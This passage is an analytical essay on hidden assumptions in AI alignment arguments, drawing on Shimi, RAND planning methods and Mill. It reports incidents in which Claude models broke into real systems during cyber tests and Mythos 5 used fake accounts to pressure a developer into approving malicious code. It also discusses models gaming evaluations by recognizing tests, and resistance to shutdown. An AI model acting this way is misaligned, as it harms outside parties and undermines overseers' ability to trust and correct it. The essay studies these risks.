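People who disagree about what advanced AI will do often share assumptions about method, such as how much a test of a small system reveals about a larger one. Adam Shimi's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022), written at the AI safety company Conjecture, lists six assumptions that serve most of science and engineering well but may fail for alignment. The phrase "epistemological vigilance" comes from the French philosopher of science Gaston Bachelard. Pierre Bourdieu and two fellow sociologists borrowed it for the habit of constantly questioning the assumptions behind one's own concepts and methods. Shimi's example of lacking this habit is a sociologist who asks children to sort their games into three categories the sociologist chose, then treats the result as evidence that the categories are sound.

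The threat to each assumption is strong optimization, Shimi's term for pushing the world toward a particular outcome with great power and skill. Shimi asks readers only to consider whether the assumptions hold. Conjecture goes further in an appendix and expects all six to "break by default" unless people find ways to enforce them.

### Bounds, experiments and second chances

Engineers usually know roughly how much stress a design will face, such as the range of winds and loads a bridge has to withstand. Shimi uses "boundedness" for this assumption that a problem has limits and that people can estimate them. Most cryptography relies on it too. The usual guarantee for a cipher covers attackers whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length, such as its square or cube. None of the standard methods would work against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

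Shimi knows of no limit on how far an AI could reshape the world except the laws of physics, which are too loose to help a designer. Some fields manage without limits. Theorists of distributed computing, for example, design programs that work no matter how long messages take to arrive. Alignment researchers could look for a solution that needs no limit, find a real limit low enough to be useful, or impose one. But Shimi objects when people assume a limit because it makes the problem solvable, and calls this "not an argument, just a wish".

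Even existing models' limits have proved hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do. METR couldn't get one and said it would need more hard tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This bound is useful, but it rests partly on trends in earlier models and information from Anthropic, and it covers only one model. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead.

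The second assumption, direct access, is that researchers can experiment on the thing they want to understand. People who study fluids or brains can do this, but alignment researchers in 2022 could not, because no AI could reshape the world to the degree that worried them. Geologists and archaeologists have a similar problem with events in the distant past, though they can examine what those events left behind.

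Since then, researchers have gained some direct access to capable AI agents at work in the companies that make them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. But nobody can experiment on a superintelligence yet, and outsiders need a company's permission to study its strongest models. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check most of the best evidence for them.

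The third assumption, iteration, is that people can safely try something, watch it fail and try again. Shimi was surprised to learn how often things broke in the Apollo program. The Saturn V rocket's engines shook violently, secondary engines blew up, and metal sheets warped in simulated space temperatures. Astronauts reached the Moon and came back largely because engineers tested everything in as many conditions as they could and kept fixing what broke. If a superintelligence pursued the wrong goal, there might be nobody left to fix it. Shimi concludes that people must either solve the problem before they run such a system or find guarantees that experimenting with it is safe.

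Iteration still works to some degree at current levels of AI ability. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made over the following month. The company could learn from these failures because they were survivable.

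People also have to notice a failure before they can learn from it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic found it in August, after coming across more transcripts while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The wider search is reassuring, but anyone who released a model during the seven months before the incident was found could not have learned from it.

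### When the present is a poor guide

Relaxed ergodicity is the most technical of Shimi's assumptions. In physics, a system is ergodic if its averages over a long time match its averages over all the states it could be in, weighted by their probability. This is one reason physicists can predict the pressure of a gas in a box without tracking every molecule. Shimi relaxes this to the assumption that, for almost any path the system might take, averaging over its possible behavior now gives a good estimate of its behavior later.

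Optimization undermines such estimates because it makes improbable states probable. Random bank errors would almost never move a company's entire balance into one stranger's account, but a thief could arrange that. Shimi sees instrumental convergence as a rough prediction of which improbable states a powerful AI would bring about. Shimi also borrows the writer Nassim Taleb's idea of Extremistan, which covers settings, such as many financial bets, where one outlier can matter more than everything before it.

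This is a good reason not to extrapolate carelessly from today's models, but it doesn't show what to expect instead. If present behavior is a poor guide, researchers have to rely more on theory, and the leading theories are disputed. Someone who rejects encouraging results from current models because the future will be different should be equally wary of alarming ones.

Closedness is the assumption that scientists can study something in isolation, or in a simplified setting, without losing what matters. This assumption can fail even when mathematicians have proved that a cipher is safe. An attacker may still work out the key through a side-channel attack, for example by measuring the chip's power consumption, which the proof leaves out. A powerful AI might likewise exploit some feature of the world that its designers left out of their model. Shimi thinks researchers who do practical work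 on alignment are less alert to this danger than theorists, perhaps because closed systems are the norm in machine learning.

Closedness clearly failed in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Claude's instructions, in tests built by an outside partner, described a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had left Claude connected to the open internet, and it broke into the systems of real organizations. Because the connection came from human error and no AI had to discover an exotic side channel, the incidents support Shimi's conclusion better than the reason for it.

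In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. The boundary that failed was the intended scope of the task, which nothing physically enforced.

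Shimi's last assumption is that a system responds to interventions in a "Newtonian" way. In Newton's mechanics, anyone who knows the forces on an object can calculate how it will move. Cancer's response to treatment is often harder to predict. If a drug blocks only some of the signaling pathways that a tumor depends on, the tumor may adapt and use the others. Similarly, if developers train an AI not to use one harmful method, it might reach the same result by another, or learn to hide what it is doing.

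The name has caused confusion, and Shimi admits to being least satisfied with it. In the comments on a forum copy of Conjecture's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, readers suggested "linear", "thermodynamic" and "predictable dynamics" instead, though a reply pointed out that Newtonian physics isn't linear. One reader noticed that Shimi seemed to be describing two different problems. In a complex system such as the weather, interventions are hard to predict and may turn out better or worse than expected. A strong optimizer looks for ways around obstacles, like a burglar who finds the front door locked and tries the windows. More computing power and better data might help with the weather, but a defense against a strong optimizer has to cover every way around it.

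This assumption is at issue in a current dispute. Anthropic and the UK institute both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognized that they were being tested. In the first case, developers changed the models' behavior as they intended, but in the second, the models may behave no better outside tests. Cotra raises the same doubt about the alignment benchmarks that companies publish, because it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game them.

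### Do the failures compound, and who is making the assumptions?

Shimi also argues that the failure of one assumption can cause another to fail, and calls this a "vicious synergy". Without bounds, nobody can say how bad a failed first attempt would be, so iteration is no longer safe. Without safe iteration, researchers can't wait until a dangerous system exists and then study it, so they have to work without direct access to one. Side channels and unexpected reactions to interventions add ways for the future to differ from the present, which makes extrapolation worse.

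The links also work in the other direction, which Shimi doesn't discuss. Establishing one assumption may let us recover several others. For example, a trustworthy limit on what an AI can do would make experiments on it safer, and those experiments would show how it reacts to training and which side channels it finds.

A commenter on the forum asked whether these assumptions were supposed to belong to developers, alignment researchers, the AI itself, or the people it should be aligned with. After finishing the essay, the commenter decided that they were standard assumptions of science that don't apply to AI safety, and proposed calling them challenges and reversing their names, so that "boundedness" would become "unboundedness". The new names might well be clearer, but calling a challenge "unboundedness" presupposes that there is no bound, which the original name leaves open.

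A more serious question is who holds these assumptions, because it is easy to refute premises that nobody relies on. Shimi identifies one clear case, the proposal to put off work on aligning advanced AI until such AI exists, which takes safe iteration for granted. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimistic picture also depends on iteration, since they expect companies to discover a machine's flaws while the stakes are still low. But they state this premise explicitly and defend it with evidence from self-driving cars, so critics can dispute it. For the other assumptions on the list, a critic would have to show that someone's conclusion depends on them.

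### Unbounded atomic optimization

Conjecture's follow-up essay *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (July 2022) combines the main worries into a single idea, unbounded atomic optimization. Optimization here means pushing the physical world into a target set of states. Reaching a smaller or more distant set takes more optimization, as does reaching it with greater certainty or keeping the world there afterward. "Unbounded" means that the amount of optimization is finite but has no known limit. "Atomic" comes from distributed computing, where an atomic operation is one that no other process can observe half finished. Conjecture uses the word for optimization that people can't interrupt in practice, even if interrupting it is physically possible.

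An AI that rapidly improved itself would be hard to interrupt because it would act too fast, but a slower one could be hard to interrupt too. People might be unable to tell what it is doing, because companies have put performance ahead of understanding. Or stopping it might require people across the entire world economy to agree, with large rewards for anyone who kept going. Several pessimists who don't expect sudden self-improvement have described disasters of this last kind.

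Conjecture uses the idea to explain why aligning an AI differs from aligning a society through laws or a company through incentives. Those efforts can also have large effects, but they move slowly enough for people to change course, just as cathedral builders had decades to notice and repair cracks.

Even a modest goal could be dangerous under these conditions. Suppose someone asks an AI to make sure the United States produces 20 billion paperclips a year, about twice the current number. If the AI has to reach that number with very high probability and keep production there permanently, it can always use more power to make the result a little more secure. With enough power, it might restructure the Earth so that nothing, including people, could interfere with paperclip production.

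The example shows that the argument for catastrophe doesn't always require a goal of getting as much of something as possible, but it does require a goal that demands near certainty and permanence. Most real requests demand neither. For example, a factory manager who hit the target in most years would be doing fine. Conjecture recognizes this and suggests asking whether realistic goals have these properties.

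Conjecture's best guess is that an AI that does maximize something will cause disaster only if two further conditions hold. The outcomes people had in mind must score far below the maximum, and there must be some physically reachable score above which every possible outcome is terrible. For example, someone who asks for money is thinking of enough for a comfortable life, which is far less than the largest number that a universe full of computers could store.

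Conjecture also argues that unbounded atomic optimization is at least as probable as any specific story about AI risk, since each story describes one way for it to happen. The logic is sound, because a general claim can't be less likely than a scenario that would make it true. But this only sets a minimum probability. If every scenario is very improbable, the general claim may be too, and thinking of another scenario doesn't make the world more dangerous. Whether unbounded atomic optimization would be catastrophic also depends on the further conditions about goals.

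So the premise of unboundedness needs its own defense. Conjecture argues that technology keeps giving people more power over the world, that AI is an especially powerful way to apply technology, and that nobody knows where this stops. Not knowing the limit is a good reason to design defenses carefully, but it isn't evidence that the limit is high. The essay concedes that the concept "assumes the hardness of the problem", and that people may have time to adapt and intervene if each new AI is only slightly more powerful than the last. Its author is dubious and says such hopes look more like wishful thinking than arguments. But the belief that progress will be too fast for anyone to intervene needs evidence just as much as the belief that it won't.

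A commenter on Shimi's first essay argued that engineers have already optimized the world a great deal, so it is far from certain that a superintelligence could do things that ordinary people can't. The commenter called this a crux for much of their optimism. If most of the easy improvements are gone, an AI has fewer surprises left to find.

Someone replied that the important question is speed. A superintelligence might need only a year or two to discover what would take people 100 years, such as how to build self-replicating factories or customized biological weapons, and people would not yet have developed defenses. This is a strong reply if the century of progress depends mostly on thinking. If it depends on slow experiments, construction or clinical trials, even a very intelligent machine would have to wait for the results, and people might notice what it was doing. The reply assumes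 that thinking is the main bottleneck, which is more specific and easier to investigate than the assumption that AI has no known limits.

Shimi's six warnings are therefore less independent than they look. Most of the reasons for doubting the assumptions depend on very strong optimization, so evidence for or against AI getting close to it would strengthen or weaken nearly all the warnings at once.

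### How far does a finding of low risk carry?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how these assumptions enter a real safety judgment. It covers models that existed by July 15, including one the company had not released. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report.

Unlike most arguments about AI risk, this one has numbered main premises. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic also claims that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior, and that its analysis of possible threats is sufficient.

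Several of these claims depend on Shimi's assumptions. Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models as evidence about newer ones, which works only if the newer ones are similar in the relevant ways. It also relies on its own assessment of the models' alignment, which is weaker evidence if they behave differently when they recognize a test. A claim that the threat analysis is sufficient assumes that it omits nothing important. Anthropic acknowledges some of this in its list of limitations, which includes the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", and that models notice tests more often than the company believes.

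Three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

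Anthropic and the reviewers reached the same conclusion, but how long it will hold depends on the reasons for it. For misalignment to cause a catastrophe, a model has to be both misaligned and capable of succeeding. If, to use invented numbers, there were a 20% chance that a model was dangerously misaligned and a 1% chance that it would succeed if it were, the overall risk would be 0.2%. A 1% chance of misalignment and a 20% chance of success would give the same figure. If a stronger model were no more likely to be misaligned but would succeed half the time, the risk would rise to 10% in the first case and only 0.5% in the second. Jurkovic and colleagues' reasoning is closer to the first case, so their agreement about the models of July 2026 is little reassurance about much stronger ones.

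The review was itself fairly lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their criticism concerns the evidence for alignment and does not show that the models are misaligned, so Anthropic's training may work better than its report could demonstrate.

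One remedy is to say in advance which future models a finding covers. According to METR (2025), Anthropic did this in an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, arguing that its assessment would also apply to future models within a specified scope. This makes the assumption about future models explicit, so anyone can ask whether a new model falls within the scope.

The reassurance from limited capabilities may already have been weakening when Anthropic wrote its August report. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk from automated R&D too. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. If AI speeds up that research, stronger models will arrive sooner, and a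 finding that depends on weak models will stop holding sooner. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. That gives evaluators more time, but it doesn't establish a limit on what later models can do.

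## Why state an assumption that may be true?

In 1987, researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, found that a proposed US military doctrine relied on an unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The assumption was reasonable and turned out to be right, but the planners hadn't noticed that they needed to keep it true. As James Dewar recounts in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), the discovery led to changes in the doctrine, which then explicitly addressed how important it was to keep the lead.

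RAND's earlier guide to the same method, also called *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organization's plans or operations. The definition deliberately leaves out whether the assertion is true, because people often disagree about what counts as a fact. For instance, some people would insist it is a fact that the Russian army will be the main military threat to the United States, while others would call it a judgment. RAND treats it as an assumption either way, so calling a claim an assumption does not imply that it is false.

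### Debate, teaching and research

Shimi takes a similar view of the six assumptions about method, and welcomes arguments that one of them holds for alignment. Shimi objects to researchers who never consider the assumptions. In the essay for Conjecture, Shimi claims that writing them down has three benefits.

One reason to state an assumption that may be true is that doing so focuses debate. People often argue about several related questions without finding the belief they disagree about. Naming the candidates makes that belief easier to find. This worked at least once in the comments on the essay, where a reader identified the limits of optimization as a crux for much of their optimism. But other readers puzzled over what "Newtonian" meant, so a name helps only if both sides understand it the same way, and even then finding the crux doesn't settle the disagreement.

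Shimi also hopes the list will help newcomers to alignment, who can easily carry over unsuitable habits from other sciences. This benefit is harder to judge, and Shimi concedes that one essay is far from enough to teach the skill. Newcomers might also just memorize that all six assumptions fail, which would replace one set of unexamined beliefs with another.

Finally, stating assumptions gives researchers questions to work on. The physicist Richard Feynman advised people to keep a dozen favorite problems in mind and try every new trick on each of them. Shimi uses the list of assumptions this way while reading the history of science. The assumptions don't have to be true for this purpose, since a proof that people can safely experiment on powerful AI would be at least as valuable as a proof that they can't.

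### Where a conclusion stops applying

Sociologists who survey a random sample of people assume that what they are studying doesn't depend on exactly who knows whom, because random sampling destroys that information. Shimi gives this as an example of an assumption built into a respectable tool. The assumption is harmless in a study of car ownership, but it could ruin a study of how rumors spread. A reader who knows about the assumption can tell the two cases apart.

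The claim that an AI will resist being switched off is also easier to use when its conditions are stated, such as the condition that the AI has goals that reach past the shutdown. An engineer can then see that the argument might apply to an agent built to run a business for months, but probably doesn't apply to a system that answers one question at a time.

Conclusions can also become outdated. Dewar and colleagues ask planners to choose a time horizon before they look for weak assumptions, because every assumption is vulnerable over a long enough time. If a safety argument rests on an unstated assumption about what models can't yet do, people may keep citing its conclusion after the assumption stops being true.

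But an author can abuse conditions by adding a new one whenever a prediction fails, until nothing could refute the claim. Stating the conditions before the evidence comes in makes this harder.

### Mill's dead dogma

The British philosopher John Stuart Mill made the best-known case for questioning true beliefs in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that however true an opinion is, people who don't discuss it fully and often will hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". They forget the reasons for it, so they may abandon it at the first plausible objection. Often they also forget what it means. Mill's main example is the Christians of his time, who sincerely believed that the poor are blessed and that a rich man can hardly enter heaven, but rarely let these beliefs affect how they lived.

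Something similar can happen to the argument about the off switch. Someone who has heard only the slogan about fetching the coffee, and only from people who agree with it, will not know what to say about a machine whose goal is to be shut down. Optimists who repeat the reply that people can always pull the plug can just as easily forget what it requires.

Mill considers the objection that geometry students understand their theorems although nobody disputes them. He agrees, but says that mathematics is special because all the argument is on one side. On most other subjects, the truth depends on weighing conflicting reasons, so a person who can't answer the other side's reasons has no ground for preferring either opinion. Arguments about AI involve both kinds of question. Proof can settle whether Thornley's theorem about the shutdown button follows from its six assumptions, but judging whether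 real AI systems will satisfy those assumptions requires weighing conflicting reasons.

Mill doesn't want disagreement to last forever either. He says that we could almost measure human well-being by how many important truths people no longer dispute. But he thinks people lose something when the opposition disappears, and he would like teachers to find a substitute, such as Socrates' questioning, which showed people that they didn't understand their own opinions. Students need to hear objections from people who believe them, not just a teacher's summary of the other side.

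Some later research supports Mill. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) cites academic studies of groups that appointed a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. Having a devil's advocate didn't necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and it sometimes made them more confident in the view they already preferred. Other studies have been more favorable to the technique. Still, a team of pessimists shouldn't assume it has heard the optimists' case just because it asked one member to play the optimist.

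Mill's evidence is history and observation, and he probably overstates how much a belief needs opponents. An electrician doesn't need a debate to remember that live wires are dangerous. Mill partly accepts this, noting that people often learn what a proverb means only when they suffer some misfortune. But nobody has experience with a superintelligence, so understanding claims about one depends more on argument.

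### Planning around an assumption

A plan can fail because of an assumption that everyone involved has forgotten. Dewar points out that this often happens to successful organizations, whose original assumptions become routine and hard to challenge because everyone accepts them. RAND developed assumption-based planning to find such assumptions in an existing plan and prepare for their failure. *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies* (Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues) applies the method to terrorism, where strong emotions and deep uncertainty make it hard for experts and the public to compare policies. Debates about AI also involve strong emotions and deep uncertainty.

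Dewar explains the method with a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio. The planner lists the plan's assumptions, then looks for any that are both load-bearing (the plan depends heavily on them) and vulnerable (events could plausibly overturn them). The assumption that the other person is free that evening is load-bearing for any dinner for two. It is vulnerable for a first date but fairly safe for a spouse's birthday.

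The remaining steps deal with the assumptions that are both. A signpost is a warning that one of them is failing, such as a forecast of rain. A shaping action makes an assumption more likely to hold, and a hedging action prepares for its failure. If the car is unreliable, getting it repaired is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbor's is a hedging action.

Suppose an AI company plans to test each new model before releasing it and to strengthen its safeguards whenever the tests reveal a dangerous new ability. The plan assumes that each model will be only somewhat more capable than the last, that the tests work, and that managers will delay a release if the safeguards aren't ready.

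Gradual progress is a load-bearing assumption, meaning that the company would have to change its plan significantly if the assumption were false. If a new model turned out far more capable than the one before it, the company would finish training it with only the safeguards it had built for the weaker model.

To judge whether the assumption is vulnerable, the company picks a period, say two years, and looks for plausible events that would make the assumption false within that time, even if they aren't likely. Examples include AI that greatly speeds up AI research and a much better training method.

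People tend to extend current trends when they imagine the future, and Dewar and colleagues describe an exercise meant to break the habit. They asked 16 experts to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep and having to guess what the US Army was now doing. Before guessing, the experts could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Their questions showed which changes they thought were possible and important. The AI company's staff could try the same exercise with a two-year sleep.

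The next step is to choose signposts. Dewar and colleagues give the example of Shell, an oil company that was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The investment depended on gas prices holding up, but they could fall sharply if the Soviet Union opened to the West and European countries stopped limiting their purchases of its gas. Shell's planners therefore identified people who might lead such an opening, including Mikhail Gorbachev. The AI company might set aside tasks that it expects only the model after next to manage, and treat early success on them as a warning.

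Good signposts are unambiguous and hard to fake, which is difficult to achieve. In RAND's work for the Army, one possible future had the United Nations replacing the United States as the world's policeman, but a single UN peacekeeping mission would not have shown that this was happening. Likewise, a single surprising test score would not show that the company's assumption had failed. Dewar and colleagues also mention military opponents who send false messages, and an AI that recognized a test might similarly hide what it could do. The company would do better to use several signposts, have outsiders check some of them, and decide in advance which combination would count as a failure of the assumption. It should also test models partway through training, because a warning may come too late if the model is already finished.

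As a shaping action, the company could limit the increase in computing power from one model to the next. Hedging takes more imagination, because the planners have to treat a possible failure as if it had already happened. The staff might imagine that a model has jumped two generations ahead and ask what they would wish they had done. They would probably want harder tests, a secure place to run the model, and a prior agreement about who can halt its training. These would be useful even if progress stayed gradual, and the company can prepare them while still expecting gradual progress.

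### What it costs to spell things out

Nobody can state every premise of an argument. The English writer and logician Lewis Carroll, best known for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, made the point with a joke in 1895. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts two statements:

- (A) If two things each equal some third thing, they equal each other.
- (B) Two sides of a particular triangle each equal some third thing.

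The conclusion, Z, is that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but challenges Achilles to make it accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then needs D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on without end. According to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Carroll received no replies to the piece in his lifetime, but it is now a classic in the philosophy of logic.

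Achilles goes wrong when he agrees to treat a rule for drawing conclusions as one more premise. Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* quotes the philosopher Peter Winch, who took the dialogue to show that learning to infer is "learning to do something" that explicit rules cannot fully capture.

This is a good reason not to demand every premise, but most demands in the debate about AI are not like the Tortoise's. If a critic asks whether an AI has goals for what happens after it is shut down, the answer could be no, and that would matter to the argument. The Tortoise's premise C, by contrast, adds nothing that anyone could investigate. A critic can reasonably stop asking once the next premise would only repeat that the conclusion follows. Dewar would stop earlier, since every plan assumes that the sun will rise tomorrow and nobody needs to write that down. But a dangerous assumption,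 such as that a dinner guest likes seafood, can look just as trivial.

People can also ask only one side to state its assumptions. A skeptic might make pessimists defend every step toward catastrophe while accepting without question that people will keep control of AI, or a pessimist might do the reverse. The side that has to state its assumptions will look weaker because more of them are visible. Critics and defenders of the case for catastrophe were still arguing in 2026 about who bears the burden of proof.

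Mill would tolerate some of this. He thought that as long as popular opinion is one-sided, one-sided defenders of unpopular opinions are useful because they force people to notice what they have overlooked. This works for a public that hears both sides, but not for a reader who sees only one. Dewar and colleagues found a related problem inside organizations, where politics influences which assumptions people treat as important. They recommend listing the important assumptions as apolitically as possible, so that everyone can see where politics enters and dissenters can make their case. For AI, that means asking the pessimist why training would produce dangerous goals and the optimist why methods of control would keep up.

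A third worry is that stating a true premise makes people doubt it. Passengers would be alarmed if a pilot announced that the flight plan assumed the wings would stay on, even though it does. Mill answered a similar objection, that questioning a creed could only do harm. He replied that people can seldom shut out discussion entirely, and that beliefs held without reasons collapse easily once it starts. His argument is about the long run and doesn't address how much doubt a statement causes when people first hear it. A more practical answer is for writers to say how confident they are. They can describe an assumption as nearly certain and include it only because so much depends on it.

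If an author lists every assumption, readers may miss the two or three that matter. Dewar says any significant plan has dozens or hundreds of assumptions, most of them unimportant or very safe. Dewar and colleagues set no maximum, though they say 2,000 is clearly too many. They advise planners to include too much at first, then cut assumptions based on how likely each is to fail and how much damage that would do.

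In their work for the Army, Dewar and colleagues examined a plan for future warfare. They and its writers agreed on 23 assumptions behind it, 15 explicit and eight implicit. After matching these with events that could overturn them, the team kept only four to study in detail. The team later judged that, of nine examples from the original list, only the implicit ones were arguably important. This is one case, and they were judging their own work, but it suggests that an author's published list of assumptions may be a poor guide to what the argument depends on.

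### Does the exercise improve judgment?

The most relevant evidence comes from intelligence agencies, where analysts doing a key assumptions check write down the assumptions behind their reading of the evidence and question each one. American agencies began using this and other structured techniques more often after they wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Artner and colleagues found that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether the techniques worked.

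Reviewers in a small pilot study read 63 intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014. Only 18 showed signs of a structured technique, and only one relied mainly on an assumptions check. In that paper, analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. For each, they weighed the evidence, gave their degree of confidence, noted any dissent and considered what would follow if the assumption was wrong. The reviewers thought this helped the analysts discuss a wider range of outcomes. They also found a paper without such a check that relied on a crucial and questionable assumption.

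These are the reviewers' opinions of the papers' quality. The reviewers did not measure whether the predictions came true, and the best analysts may have been more willing to use the techniques. One paper is also far too few to support a general claim about assumptions checks.

Experiments have mostly tested other techniques. Artner and colleagues describe a 2000 study in which a structured way of testing hypotheses markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another. A 2004 experiment tested analysis of competing hypotheses, in which people compare rival explanations and look for evidence against each. The method reduced participants' tendency to favor evidence for what they already believed, but only if they had no professional background in intelligence. Both methods ask people to do much more than list assumptions. Dhami (2019) found little evidence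 of how analysts apply structured techniques or whether those techniques work.

A more recent study, *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts* (Manger and van der Weide, 2025), did compare careful reasoning with what later happened. It examined 105 reports that trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces wrote between 2018 and 2023. Manger and van der Weide scored each report from 0 to 21 for rigor on seven criteria, including how well the analysts separated information from their own assumptions and judgments. More rigorous reports were more likely to predict events correctly.

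Rigor was weakly linked to the accuracy of the stated probabilities. Manger and van der Weide measured that accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. In its simplest form, the score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, however well its author reasoned. Manger and van der Weide suggest that the many 50% forecasts may have weakened the relationship. They also found that these forecasts were less rigorous than the successful predictions.

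Even the clearer result doesn't show that stating assumptions causes better forecasts. Nobody assigned the trainees to be more or less rigorous, so the more able ones may have both written better reports and made better predictions. Separating out assumptions was also only one of the seven criteria.

The scoring system came from the standards that American agencies set for their analysts, and those standards rest on hidden assumptions too. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman identify three in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*: that people can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture the main elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. Anyone who recommends an assumptions check as a way to make better forecasts about AI also makes the last assumption.

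Argument mapping, in which people diagram how premises support a conclusion, is a more visual way to reveal gaps. In the same journal issue as the Dutch study, Jeremy Levin proposes it as a way for intelligence analysts to judge how certain their conclusions are when they have little data, but he doesn't test whether it makes them more accurate. Teachers also use argument maps in critical thinking courses. Even a large gain on a reasoning test would be only indirect evidence about forecasting, though, because test questions have known answers and most of the disputed premises about superintelligence don't.

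RAND has little proof that its own method works either. Dewar admits that it is difficult to count the surprises it has prevented. He gives the example of a manufacturing company whose plans in late 2000 seemed to assume that the economy would keep booming. The head of planning was taken aback when told this and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished. Dewar says the fall didn't take the company entirely by surprise, though it wasn't entirely prepared. Dewar and colleagues observe that tracking one plan over time can't show whether a planning method works without a competing plan for comparison. Such a comparison would be fairly easy to make with forecasts about AI. Researchers could randomly assign some forecasters to check their assumptions first, then score everyone's predictions a year later.

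## How are hidden assumptions found, and what do the disputes turn on?

An assumptions check only covers assumptions that someone has noticed. The most direct way to find the others is to reconstruct the argument. The reader writes down the conclusion and the author's stated premises, adds the weakest premise that would make the conclusion follow, and then checks whether the conclusion still follows if that added premise is false. If it doesn't, the argument depends on an assumption the author left out.

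The weakest premise is the one that claims the least. It must also be about the world, so it can't merely repeat the argument, as the empty premises Govier described do.

Optimists sometimes argue that AI risk is manageable because people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found a version of this argument in a podcast interview with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who described the process as a game of cat and mouse. The argument works only if the pattern continues with AI and the countermeasures arrive in time. On timing, LeCun needs to assume only that people will survive the early failures in good enough shape to respond, not that every failure will be minor. If the first serious failure of a very capable AI leaves nobody able to stop it, the conclusion doesn't follow, even though all the historical examples are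 still true.

History supports the missing premise less than it seems to. If a technology had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to write about it, so the lack of such cases is weak evidence. The disasters that people did recover from are better evidence because they suggest that technologies rarely do unlimited damage, but none of those technologies could make its own plans.

In the same interview, LeCun gave reasons to think that early failures will be survivable, which the slogan about countermeasures leaves out. He expected superintelligence to emerge gradually, starting with systems about as smart as a cat, with developers adding guardrails along the way. He also expected many groups to build AI at once, so people could use the good systems against any that went rogue.

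The same steps work on a pessimist's argument. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared controlling a superintelligence forever to building a perpetual motion machine. A guarantee of permanent safety, he argued, would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug. Nobody has managed anything like that, so nobody can guarantee safety. His conclusion that the problem of control is effectively unsolvable follows only if nothing short of a guarantee counts as a solution. But people fly in airliners whose software has bugs, because most bugs are survivable. Yampolskiy replies that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance. His argument and LeCun's therefore both depend on whether people could recover from AI's early failures.

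### Changing a single belief

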